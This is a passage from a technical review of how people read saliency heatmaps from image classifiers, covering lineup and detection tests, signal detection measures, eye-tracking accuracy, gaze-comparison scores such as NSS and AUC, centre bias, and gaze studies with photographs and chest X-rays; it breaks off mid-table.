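Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, describe a formal statistical method that uses null displays, which they call the lineup after the police procedure. The researcher puts the plot of the real data in a random position among 19 null plots and asks a viewer which of the 20 looks most different. If the real data have no more structure than the null data, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, or 0.05.

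The method addresses a common tendency to see patterns in random noise when reading graphs, which *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) calls apophenia. The paper opens with six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, reproduced in the lecture slides *Vision and Perception*. One map shows real data, and the other five show simulations in which deaths have no geographical pattern. With six maps instead of 20, a viewer who guesses at random has a one-in-six chance of picking the real one.

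Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* that people almost always find something in a single plot, so several plots are shown at once to test whether the pattern is more than chance would produce. They cite a published analysis in which scientists saw a clear separation between groups of genes that did not differ at all.

A lineup of heatmaps could use one photograph throughout, with one heatmap from the trained network and 19 from networks with different random weights. Viewers don't have to say in advance what they are looking for, so the test would detect a difference in position, shape or texture. They must not have seen the real heatmap before, because they could then pick it out by recognizing it.

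Several viewers provide stronger evidence than one. If five people guess independently, the chance that at least two of them pick the real display is:

$$P(X\ge 2)=1-0.95^5-5(0.05)(0.95^4)\approx 0.023$$

Buja and colleagues print this kind of probability as P(X ≤ *k*), the chance of *k* successes or fewer. That must be a slip, since they then say the result can be as small as 0.05<sup>*K*</sup> if all *K* viewers pick the real plot, which is true only of the chance of *k* successes or more.

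With many viewers, even a low success rate can be convincing evidence that the real plot looks different from the others. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes a lineup of 20 plots about a presidential election in which 12 of 72 people chose the real one. Guessing would produce 3.6 correct choices on average, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 0.0002 if the choices were independent. A lineup of heatmaps could likewise show that a visible difference exists even when most people don't see it.

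### When viewers share a lineup

Viewers who see the same 20 displays may not make independent choices, even if they never speak to each other. If one null heatmap happens to have a bright blob on the bird's head, it will attract many of them. The real heatmap could also have such a blob by chance, and then several people would pick it even though it carried no more information than the others.

VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues allow for this in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference* by treating each panel's attractiveness as random. They use a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total probability of 1 among the panels. A single number, α, controls how unequal the shares are. When α is large, every panel attracts about the same number of viewers, and when it is small, one or two panels attract most of them. The table shows the calculation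 for five viewers of a 20-panel lineup.

| How unequal the panels are | Chance that two viewers pick the same panel | Chance that at least two of five pick the real panel by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive | 5% | 0.023 |
| α = 1 | 10% | 0.036 |
| α = 0.1 | 37% | 0.064 |

In the last row, a result that seemed significant at the usual 0.05 level no longer is. Making new null heatmaps for each viewer would only partly solve the problem, because everyone would still see the same real heatmap. A study that uses many photographs, with a separate lineup for each, depends less on any single photograph.

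A viewer might correctly pick the real heatmap because it is slightly brighter, without any idea what the network used. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) notes that researchers can ask viewers what led them to their choice, which an ordinary statistical test doesn't allow. With heatmaps, a viewer who answered "the highlighting is on the beak" would have noticed something different from one who answered "it has more contrast".

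### Showing only null displays

Buja and colleagues also propose a companion exercise called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. The viewer sees a series of null plots and reports any structure in them. Every such report is false, so the proportion of plots in which the viewer reports structure measures how readily they over-interpret this kind of picture. If a radiologist looked at 20 heatmaps from untrained networks and thought the network had found the fracture in six of them, the rate would be 30%.

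Viewers who know that all the plots are null will stop looking carefully. Buja and colleagues suggest that the computer insert the real plot at a random point with a known probability. This gives the viewer a reason to stay alert, and the person running the session can't reveal when the real plot will appear. The exercise also shows which features mislead people most often. For heatmaps, these could be outlines of the object, central blobs or something else.

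Rates may differ between people and between tasks, so one radiologist's 30% would be weak evidence of another's performance. The exercise is also limited because a viewer who never sees anything in any heatmap gets a perfect score.

### Hits and false alarms

To tell a careful viewer from one who always says no, the researcher needs to mix real and null heatmaps and ask about each one separately. The question might be whether the heatmap comes from a network that has learned to recognise the object. A yes counts as a hit for a real heatmap and a false alarm for a null one.

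Signal detection theory, a standard approach in the study of perception, turns the two rates into two measures:

$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})$$

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hits})+z(\text{false alarms})\right]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The value of *d′* shows how well the viewer tells real heatmaps from null ones, and it is zero when the two rates are equal. The sign of *c* shows which answer the viewer leans towards, negative for yes and positive for no.

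Suppose a designer tests two ways of drawing the same saliency maps, with equal numbers of real and null maps.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms | 50% | 10% |
| *d′* | 0.84 | 1.54 |
| *c* | −0.42 | 0.51 |
| Correct answers overall | 65% | 75% |

People recognised more of the real heatmaps with display A than with display B, but with A they also saw learned behaviour in half the null maps. They were much better at telling real maps from null ones with B. A study that used only real heatmaps would therefore make A seem better. A designer might still prefer A for a task where missing a signal is very harmful, but could also encourage people to say yes more often with B.

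The calculation fails if someone has no false alarms, because *z* of zero is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. With no false alarms in 20 null trials, the rate becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and *z* is about −1.98.

These measures also help in planning a lineup. In a simple model, each display gives the viewer an impression of some strength, and the viewer picks the strongest. The impressions follow a bell curve, which for the real display is shifted upwards by *d′*. The chance of picking the real display out of 20 is then:

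$$P=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx$$

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one null display makes an impression weaker than *x*. One viewer would pick the real heatmap about 19% of the time with display A and 39% with display B. At least two of five independent viewers would pick it only about 24% of the time with A and 65% with B. A lineup with only five viewers could therefore easily miss a difference that people can partly see.

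A *d′* near zero can be the fault of the saliency scores or the display, not only of the viewers. Guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for trained and untrained networks, so even a perfect reader could not tell them apart. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores change when the weights become random, but a heatmap that shows only magnitude hides this. Viewers might do better with the same scores in two colours, one for positive and one for negative. Researchers should therefore compare the underlying scores before blaming either the viewers or the display.

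### Random and empty explanations in earlier studies

Some experiments have given people explanations with little or no content, but mostly to study trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a food recommendation prototype with 30 people. One group received no explanation, one received a real explanation, and one received a "placebic" explanation, which was phrased as a reason but conveyed no information. Placebic and real explanations led to similar levels of trust. The groups were too small to establish that the levels were equal, and the study did not involve heatmaps.

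Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used an image classifier in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*. People who received weak explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen its results. In this study, "meaningless" meant that the explanation did not match human logic. A heatmap that faithfully showed a classifier relying on the snow behind a wolf would count as meaningless, so the finding is about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

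We can't infer from either result what people saw. People might recognise that an explanation is empty and still trust the system because its makers took the trouble to offer one, or they might read a heatmap correctly and lose trust because the highlighted area seems irrelevant. To find that out, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether the explanation contained a pattern or where the pattern was.

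Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) came closer in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Participants saw dog-breed classifiers' predicted labels and heatmaps, and judged whether the classifiers were ready to be sold. Some were normal and others were defective, including one trained on random labels and one whose top layer the researchers had reset to random weights. The heatmaps came from three gradient-based methods. Participants relied mainly on the predicted labels and did not reliably use the heatmaps to identify the defective classifiers.

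This result doesn't show that the null maps fooled people. A participant who sees the network call a poodle a beagle doesn't need to study the heatmap. Answers to the question about selling the classifier also depend on both what people saw and how much error they would tolerate in a product. If the researchers had hidden the labels and asked whether each heatmap came from a working network, they could have calculated *d′*.

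In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), the same group, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, later tested whether explanations reveal faults that nobody is looking for. They planted artefacts in training images so that networks would rely on them. The explanations worked poorly when users did not know which artefact to expect, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network did not use. Researchers should not count a viewer's report of such an artefact as a perceptual false alarm, because the viewer read the map correctly even though the map was wrong about the network.

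### The missing study of heatmaps

No published study through 2026 seems to have used a lineup or a detection task with saliency heatmaps. In their 2022 draft, Boggust and colleagues warned that a user might "project meaning" onto a map from an untrained network, but they did not measure how many people do.

The studies closest to this test did not include meaningless maps. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, people approved or rejected maps, much as they would in a detection task, but every map came from a trained network, so the study has no false-alarm rate for meaningless maps. The people who approved many maps with too much highlighting might have approved an untrained network's maps just as readily.

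*MorphoSHAP*, a September 2026 paper on a new saliency method, includes a user study with 150 ImageNet photographs. Each participant saw 20 heatmaps, five from each of four methods, each beside a version of the photograph masked according to the heatmap. Participants had to name the object and choose which heatmaps gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

If people can name the object from a heatmap, the highlighted area contains enough of it to be recognisable, but the heatmap may still reflect nothing the network learned. The guided backpropagation maps from 2018 kept the outline of the junco even after every weight was randomised, so people could probably name the bird from those maps too.

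## What eye tracking records and how gaze is compared with a map

The experiments described so far depend on what people report, rate or choose. Eye tracking records where they look while they do it. A researcher could use it to check whether someone who called a heatmap convincing had looked at its brightest area. But recorded gaze positions are always slightly wrong, and people can look at something without taking it in.

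### How the recording works

People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, explain that only a small central part of the retina, the fovea, has enough receptors to see fine detail, so people move their eyes to point the fovea at whatever they want to see. Researchers usually take the fovea to cover about one degree of visual angle, or roughly a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. Sharpness falls steeply over the next few degrees.

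The eye stays nearly still for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), then moves quickly to the next place (a saccade). People take in very little during a saccade. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) report in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that people typically make four to six fixations in two seconds of free viewing.

Most trackers shine infrared light at the eye and film both the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, according to *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience*. Software calculates gaze direction from this video, but it must first be calibrated for each person using video of them looking at known points. In *The Impact of Ophthalmic Lens Power and Treatments on Eye Tracking Performance*, participants looked at nine targets spread across the screen for calibration, then at nine more so the researchers could measure the remaining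 error.

*The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* distinguishes three aspects of data quality. Accuracy is the distance between where a person looks and where the tracker records the gaze. Precision is how steady the recording stays while the eye is still, and data loss is the share of samples that are missing. Poor accuracy is the most serious problem for heatmap studies because it can shift a whole group of fixations in one direction, and collecting more fixations won't correct the shift.

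Most trackers that rely on the centre of the pupil are no more accurate than 0.5 degrees, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*. Manufacturers claim an accuracy of between 0.3 and 0.75 degrees for the 15 models compared in *Eye tracker calibration*, although laboratories may not achieve these figures. *Quantitative comparison of a mobile, tablet-based eye-tracker and two stationary, video-based eye-trackers* reports measured errors of 0.45 and 0.39 degrees for the stationary trackers and 0.92 degrees for the tablet-based one.

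To convert an error of *θ* degrees into pixels, we need the viewing distance *d* and the width of a pixel *s*:

$$\text{error in pixels}=\frac{d\tan\theta}{s}$$

On a 23.8-inch monitor with 1,920 pixels across, each pixel is about 0.027 cm wide. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, a gaze error of 0.5 degrees is about 19 pixels and an error of 0.92 degrees is about 35. A Grad-CAM heatmap for a ResNet-50 with the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels comes from a seven-by-seven grid. If the heatmap is shown at the input size, each cell is 32 pixels wide, and the larger error could easily put a fixation in the wrong cell. Showing the heatmap at four times the width and height makes each cell 128 pixels wide, which largely solves the problem.

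Gaze errors tend to be smaller near the middle of the calibrated area, and *Gaze Error Estimation and Linear Transformation to Improve Accuracy* describes how they can grow during an experiment. A fixation's recorded position is therefore less certain near the corner of the last heatmap than near the centre of the first.

### From gaze samples to measures

At 200 samples per second, the minimum that *From zero to lab* recommends for general cognitive studies, an eye tracker records a gaze position every five milliseconds. Software then determines which samples belong to the same fixation.

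One common rule counts any gaze movement faster than a threshold, such as 30 degrees per second, as a saccade, and the stretches in between as fixations. Another counts a group of samples as a fixation if they stay within a small area, such as one degree, for a minimum time. If a viewer's gaze rests on the edge of a bright region for 90 milliseconds, software with a minimum of 80 milliseconds records a fixation there, but software with a minimum of 100 records none. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* warns that fixation counts and durations depend on these settings, yet only seven of the 23 studies it reviews fully reported their thresholds.

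To analyse fixations, researchers often draw areas of interest, which are regions of the picture chosen to suit their question. Dwell time is the total time a viewer spends looking within an area, usually the sum of the durations of the fixations there. Time to first fixation is the time between the picture's appearance and the first fixation in the area.

Consider an invented record for a photograph of a bird, overlaid with a heatmap whose brightest spot is on a branch.

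| Time (milliseconds) | Where the viewer looks |
|---|---|
| 0 to 220 | Middle of the picture |
| 260 to 500 | Bird's head |
| 540 to 940 | Bright spot on the branch |
| 980 to 1,280 | Bird's head |

The head has a dwell time of 540 milliseconds and a time to first fixation of 260 milliseconds, compared with 400 and 540 milliseconds for the branch. The viewer looked at the head sooner and for longer, although the heatmap gave the branch the highest score.

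Large areas also get more gaze by chance. If the area around the branch covers 10% of the picture and the area around the head covers 2%, someone whose gaze wandered at random would look at the branch area five times as long as the head area. Researchers therefore need to allow for size when they compare dwell times. They should also draw the areas before seeing the gaze data and leave a margin at least as wide as the tracker's error.

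### What a fixation shows about the mind

In their 1980 theory of reading, Just and Carpenter assumed that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. If this eye-mind assumption held for heatmaps, the record above would show that the viewer thought more about the head than about the branch. The assumption is only approximately true even for reading, because readers pick up some information about the next word before they reach it. It is weaker for heatmaps, where a viewer can notice a large red area without looking directly at it.

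People can also direct attention without moving their eyes. In experiments that Posner described in 1980, participants kept their eyes on the centre of a display while a cue showed where a light would probably appear. They responded faster when the light appeared there than when it appeared elsewhere. Someone could likewise keep looking at the bird's head while judging how bright the branch is.

People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the final case. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Similarly, a doctor's fixation on the notch highlighted in the retinal photographs described earlier would not prove that the doctor had noticed the notch, let alone understood why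 the network used it.

Long fixations are especially hard to interpret. A doctor who looks at a highlighted part of an X-ray for 800 milliseconds might consider it important, might be struggling to see the bone under the colour, or might be confused about why the model highlighted that part. Dwell time alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers need another measure, such as the doctor's own rating of how important the area was to the model.

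Instructions also affect where people look. Yarbus recorded one person's eye movements over the same painting after asking them different questions. When asked how old the people were, the viewer looked mainly at their faces. Most public gaze data come from free viewing, where participants have no question to answer. A person checking a heatmap for signs of bias would probably look at different places, so we can't use free-viewing data to determine where a careful reader of a heatmap should look.

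### Scores for comparing gaze with a map

Areas of interest work best when the researcher has a few regions in mind. To compare gaze with a whole map, researchers use scores first developed for visual saliency models, which predict where people will look. Researchers can calculate these scores on any array of numbers. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), for example, applies them to maps from image classifiers without recording any gaze.

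The simplest is normalised scanpath saliency (NSS). The researcher standardises the map by subtracting its mean *μ* from every value and dividing by its standard deviation *σ*, then averages the results at the *N* fixated points:

$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s(x_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *s*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the map's value at fixation *i*. Suppose a map has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and a viewer fixates points with values of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.75. The standardised values are 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, so the NSS is their mean, 1.2. On average, the viewer looked at places 1.2 standard deviations above the map's mean. Fixations placed at random would have an average NSS of zero.

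AUC, the area under the curve, uses only the order of the values. It is the probability that a fixated point *x* has a higher value than a point *y* chosen at random from the picture, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x)>s(y)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x)=s(y)\big)$$

A perfect ordering gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Shuffled AUC uses the same formula but draws *y* from places where people looked in other pictures, so a map does not score higher for highlighting places that attract gaze whatever the picture shows.

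Correlation (CC) compares two complete maps. The researcher first turns the fixations into a fixation map *f* by blurring each one, usually by about one degree to allow for the size of the fovea and for tracking error. The score is the linear correlation between the two maps, the same statistic as in luminosity calibration:

$$\text{CC}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,f)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_f}$$

This ranges from −1 to 1. It depends on the amount of blur, so two studies may get different correlations from the same fixations.

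Information gain (IG) measures how much better a map predicts fixations than a baseline does. Both must be probability distributions, which means that their values are positive and add up to 1:

$$\text{IG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(x_i)-\log_2 b(x_i)\right]$$

Here *p* is the map's prediction and *b* is the baseline. If the map gives one fixated pixel four times the baseline probability and another fixated pixel half the baseline probability, they contribute 2 bits and −1 bit, for an average of 0.5 bits per fixation.

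Information gain is poorly suited to classifier maps because they aren't predictions of where people will look. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its maps can contain many zeros, and a single fixation on a zero makes the information gain minus infinity. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant, but the result then depends on the constant.

When researchers calculate these scores from the saliency map, the scores, like luminosity calibration, do not account for how the heatmap looks on screen. Dimming or clipping the picture could change where people look, so researchers need to say whether they are comparing gaze with the original scores or with the displayed levels.

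### Why a central blob scores well

People tend to look near the middle of a picture whatever it shows. This centre bias can make a map seem to match gaze when it contains no information about the picture.

Take an invented map in which a central blob covering 20% of the picture has the value 1 and the rest has the value 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the standardised values are 2 inside the blob and −0.5 outside. If 60% of fixations land in the blob, the NSS is:

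$$0.6\times 2+0.4\times(-0.5)=1.0$$

The AUC is also fairly high, at 0.70. But if people look at the middle 60% of the time in other pictures too, the shuffled AUC is exactly 0.5. The information gain over a baseline with the same central preference is zero.

Bylinskii and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They scored several simple maps against the fixations of 39 people on 300 photographs.

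| Map compared with the fixations | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | CC | IG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for an unlimited number of viewers | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| One other viewer's fixation map | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.53 | −8.49 |
| Central blob | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Fixation map from another picture | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −6.90 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.24 |

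The central blob scores almost as well on AUC as the fixation map of a person who looked at the same photograph. NSS separates the two much better. Information gain gives the person's map a far lower score than the blob. One viewer doesn't look at most of the picture, so their map is near zero in places where others looked, and information gain penalises this heavily.

Photographers often put the main object near the middle, where viewers tend to look, and Grad-CAM often highlights that object. Gaze and heatmap would then agree even if the viewers had never seen the heatmap. Comparing each person's fixations with the heatmap for a different photograph gives a rough estimate of how much agreement arises this way.

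The top row of the table shows that even a map based on an unlimited number of viewers would not reach an AUC of 1, because people don't all look at the same places. The amount of agreement among viewers limits how well any single map can predict their gaze. For a picture on which viewers hardly agreed, an NSS of 1.4 would be close to the best possible result, even though it might look poor on its own.

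### How the MIT/Tübingen benchmark standardised the comparison

Results from different laboratories were hard to compare until researchers agreed on pictures, baselines and scores. The *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, run by Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, has provided these for visual saliency models since 2019, when it replaced an earlier benchmark at MIT. The team keeps the fixations for three sets of test pictures secret so that developers cannot fit their models to the test data.

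| Dataset | Test pictures | Viewers per picture | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 300 indoor and outdoor scenes | 39 | 3 seconds |
| CAT2000 | 2,000 pictures in 20 categories, including cartoons and fractals | 24 | 5 seconds |
| COCO-Freeview | 1,000 everyday scenes | 10 | 5 seconds |

Even basic details can differ between accounts, as Bylinskii and colleagues give the viewing time for MIT300 as two seconds.

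The benchmark has two main reference points. The centre-bias baseline predicts fixations on one picture from fixations on all the other pictures, ignoring what the picture shows. The second predicts each viewer's fixations from those of everyone else who saw the same picture. On MIT300, most models score between the two, but on CAT2000 most do worse than the centre-bias baseline.

| | MIT300 | CAT2000 |
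|---|---|---|
| Centre bias, NSS | 1.10 | 2.09 |
| Other viewers, NSS | 2.85 | 2.49 |
| Centre bias, AUC | 0.783 | 0.845 |
| Other viewers, AUC | 0.898 | 0.884 |
| Other viewers, IG over centre bias | 1.32 bits | 0.47 bits |

An NSS of 2 would be a good result on MIT300, but on CAT2000 it would be lower than the score of the centre-bias baseline, which ignores the picture. Only one of the 29 models in the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000* has a higher NSS than that baseline.

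The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark also specifies details of the calculation that could change a result. According to its evaluation notes, it counts every fixation on the same pixel, whereas the old code counted repeated fixations once. It now calculates shuffled AUC using fixations from all other pictures instead of just ten of them. Developers must submit maps at the size of the test pictures, because resizing them afterwards could affect the scores.

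No single map can do best on every score. In their 2017 paper, Kümmerer and colleagues constructed an artificial distribution of fixations and derived the best possible map for each score from that same distribution. The maps looked very different. The best map for NSS left large areas nearly empty, while the best map for correlation was much smoother, because researchers blur the fixations before calculating correlation. Each map did best on the score it was derived for, but usually not on the others.

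Developers are therefore asked to submit a probability distribution where possible, and the benchmark derives a suitable map from it for each score. This made the rankings consistent when Kümmerer and colleagues tested six models. They also warn that comparing models' maps by eye can be very misleading, because the choice of score affected how the maps looked more than the choice of model did. A classifier's saliency map doesn't come with a distribution of predicted fixations, so researchers comparing it with gaze can't use this solution directly.

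Standardised scores can still be odd or wrong. The central blob in the 2016 table had a shuffled AUC of 0.51, but the benchmark lists 0.13 for its own centre-bias baseline on MIT300. The benchmark divides each prediction by the overall centre bias before calculating this score. A baseline that leaves out one picture's fixations is then slightly too low where people looked in that picture, which probably explains the low score. In 2023 the benchmark's team corrected its CAT2000 scores after finding that they had used the wrong amount of blur and, for information gain, the wrong baseline score.

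### Differences between datasets

A model that predicts gaze well in one laboratory may do much worse with data from another. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) tested this with five large sets of pictures, mostly photographs. A model trained on one set lost more than 40% of its information gain when tested on another. When a model was trained on four sets and tested on the fifth, 58% of that gap remained.

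Much of the difference came from simple viewing habits. The researchers built a model with fewer than 20 adjustable numbers for each dataset. These describe how strongly people favour the centre, how far fixations scatter around objects, how much the most attractive objects stand out, and which sizes of object matter. Adjusting only these numbers to the new dataset closed 76% of the remaining gap. Average information gain was 0.77 bits without the adjustment, 0.97 with it and 1.03 after training on all five datasets. Adjusting the numbers on about 50 pictures gave most of the benefit.

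A heatmap experiment has its own screen, instructions and viewing time, so a centre-bias baseline taken from published photographs could easily be wrong for it. Recording a separate baseline may not take much work, because the model needed few pictures, although the researchers tested mainly natural images.

The 2025 results also cast doubt on the usual way of estimating the ceiling. On COCO-Freeview, the model trained on all five datasets reached 1.03 bits, while predictions from the other viewers reached 0.87. The model did better even though it still made obvious mistakes, such as missing drawings that people looked at. With ten viewers per picture, the blurred fixations of nine give only a rough idea of where the tenth is likely to look, and a model trained on thousands of pictures can do better. The ceiling in a heatmap study with few viewers should therefore be treated as a rough estimate.

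### From photographs to graphics

A heatmap is partly a photograph and partly a data graphic, so findings from photographs may not fully apply to it. Cartographic maps offer a partial check because they also use colour to convey information. Wenclik and Touya (2024), in *EyeCatchingMaps, a Dataset to Assess Saliency Models on Maps*, tracked the gaze of 44 people as they viewed street, topographic and thematic maps, each for three seconds. The dataset covers 322 maps, and at least 20 people saw each one.

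Wenclik and Touya then tested two older visual saliency models, CovSal and FES, on 16 of the maps. The average correlation with gaze was 0.724 for CovSal and 0.664 for FES, compared with 0.500 and 0.483 on the MIT300 photographs. The researchers suggest that gaze is easier to predict on these maps than on photographs.

Centre bias could explain part of this. On MIT300, the centre-bias baseline has a correlation of 0.446, and the two models improve on it only slightly. On CAT2000, the baseline reaches 0.783, higher than either model's score. If people looked at the middle of the cartographic maps more consistently than at the middle of the photographs, both models could have scored well without detecting anything specific to maps. Wenclik and Touya placed some cities and rivers off-centre to study this bias, but they report no score for a centre-bias baseline.

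The averages also combine very different results for individual maps. FES had a correlation of 0.937 on one map and 0.130 on another. On a thematic map of the world, people looked mainly at dark purple regions and around the Mediterranean, while CovSal predicted they would look at the middle of Africa. Looking at the dark regions is consistent with the tendency to read darker colours as larger amounts, but one map without a legend is weak evidence for this.

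Long looks are also hard to measure in these data because the researchers set their software to detect fixations of 80 to 220 milliseconds, so it could not record a longer one as a single event. This matters little for a fixation map, but anyone studying confusion or difficulty would need the full durations. We can conclude that people's gaze on maps is partly predictable, but not that a model or baseline developed for photographs will work on heatmaps.

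### Clicks and webcams

Laboratory eye trackers are expensive, and participants have to visit the lab to use them. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) offers a cheaper substitute that works in an ordinary browser. Participants see a blurred picture and click to reveal small circles of it in full detail, which loosely imitates how the eye moves its small area of sharp vision.

The researchers ran 10 experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, testing 28 combinations of settings such as blur, circle size and viewing time. They compared participants' clicks with fixations recorded in a laboratory for photographs, web pages and data graphics, and concluded that clicks approximate fixations well on all three. The method worked best when people had a specific task, such as describing a chart. It also gave cleaner data than a similar method that continuously tracks the mouse.

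Clicking is slower and more deliberate than looking, so Kim and colleagues call the result an importance map instead of a fixation map. This could be an advantage for studying heatmaps, because a click shows that someone chose to inspect a place. However, blurring affects some heatmaps more than others. A large Grad-CAM blob stays visible when blurred, and viewers may see no need to click on it, while the fine grain of an integrated gradients map disappears. The two heatmaps could therefore attract different numbers of clicks for that reason alone. A study could avoid this by blurring only the photograph and showing the heatmap clearly on top.

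Webcam tracking records actual gaze, but less accurately than a laboratory tracker. In 2017 Kim and colleagues called it too inaccurate and too sensitive to lighting and camera quality for widespread use, and noted that filming participants' faces raises privacy concerns. Webcam tracking has improved since. Kaduk and colleagues (2023) recorded people with a webcam system and a laboratory tracker at the same time and found an average error of 1.4 degrees for the webcam, about half a degree more than for the laboratory tracker. On the monitor described above, 1.4 degrees is about 53 pixels.

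Newer systems need less setup but are not necessarily more accurate. *WebEyeTrack* (Davalos et al., 2025) reports an average error of 2.32 cm for a browser-based tracker on recordings from phones and tablets, after calibration with no more than nine samples per person. On the same monitor, that error would be about 85 pixels. A researcher could still tell which side of a large heatmap someone looked at, but not reliably whether they looked at a bright spot or the part of the photograph next to it.

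## Eye-tracking studies that involve model heatmaps

Researchers combine eye tracking with saliency maps in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a plain-image study, people look at an ordinary picture without seeing the model's saliency map, and researchers compare their gaze with the map. In a heatmap-viewing study, people look at the heatmap itself while the tracker records their gaze. Only the second kind of study can provide evidence about how people read heatmaps.

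### Gaze on ordinary photographs

In *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues (2021) used a plain-image study to evaluate SIDU, their own saliency method. SIDU turns the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer into masks, applies each mask to the photograph and runs the network on the result. A mask gets a high weight if the network's predictions stay close to those for the full photograph and differ from those under the other masks. The saliency map is the sum of the weighted masks.

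Five people looked at 100 ImageNet photographs from 10 classes, for three seconds each, and said what kind of object each one showed. The researchers blurred and combined the fixations, then compared them with maps from SIDU, RISE and Grad-CAM. Besides AUC and a rank correlation, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which in its usual form is:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_x f(x)\,\ln\frac{f(x)}{s(x)}$$

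Here *f*(*x*) is the share of gaze at point *x*, and *s*(*x*) is the share of the saliency map there. Lower scores are better, and identical maps score zero. The table also gives insertion and deletion test results for a ResNet-50 network on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | AUC with gaze | Rank correlation with gaze | KL divergence from gaze |
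|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDU | 0.658 | 0.134 | 0.771 | 0.331 | 4.30 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.135 | 0.639 | 0.197 | 8.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.629 | 0.154 | 0.683 | 0.271 | 9.79 |

SIDU matched gaze best on all three measures, but its AUC of 0.77 is hard to judge because Muddamsetty and colleagues report no score for a central blob or for one viewer compared with the others. A central blob reached 0.78 in the data from Bylinskii and colleagues, though the photographs and viewers were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. SIDU tends to cover the whole object, and if the objects were mostly near the middle, a broad central map would probably have done well too.

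Grad-CAM ranks second on AUC and correlation but last on KL divergence, probably because it sets negative values to zero. If 20% of the gaze falls on an area with only one ten-millionth of a map's total value, that area alone adds 0.2 × ln(2,000,000), or about 2.9, to the divergence.

RISE did better than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion, which test faithfulness, but worse on AUC and correlation, which measure agreement with gaze. A developer who chose between them by the gaze scores would pick Grad-CAM, even though it did worse on the faithfulness tests.

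### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Centre bias is a bigger problem with chest X-rays than with photographs, because every X-ray shows the same anatomy in roughly the same place. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, show how much this can distort results. They used eye-tracking data recorded while five radiologists each examined the same 91 X-rays and dictated reports. They compared each saliency map with the average gaze of four radiologists at a time, and used the remaining radiologist's gaze as a human benchmark.

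Their networks scored 14 labels for each X-ray. Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each label, so the researchers combined the maps in several ways. They also compared an ordinary network with one that had attention gates, which learn to turn down the signal from some parts of the image. As a simple baseline, they used an outline of the lungs and the area between them.

To correct the correlation for centre bias, they subtracted the map's correlation with the average gaze on all the X-rays:

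$$\text{corrected score}=\text{CC}(\text{gaze on this X-ray},\ \text{map})-\text{CC}(\text{average gaze},\ \text{map})$$

The Grad-CAM rows below use the equal average of all 14 maps.

| Compared with the gaze of four radiologists | Correlation | Corrected correlation | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fifth radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.735 | 0.51 |
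| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
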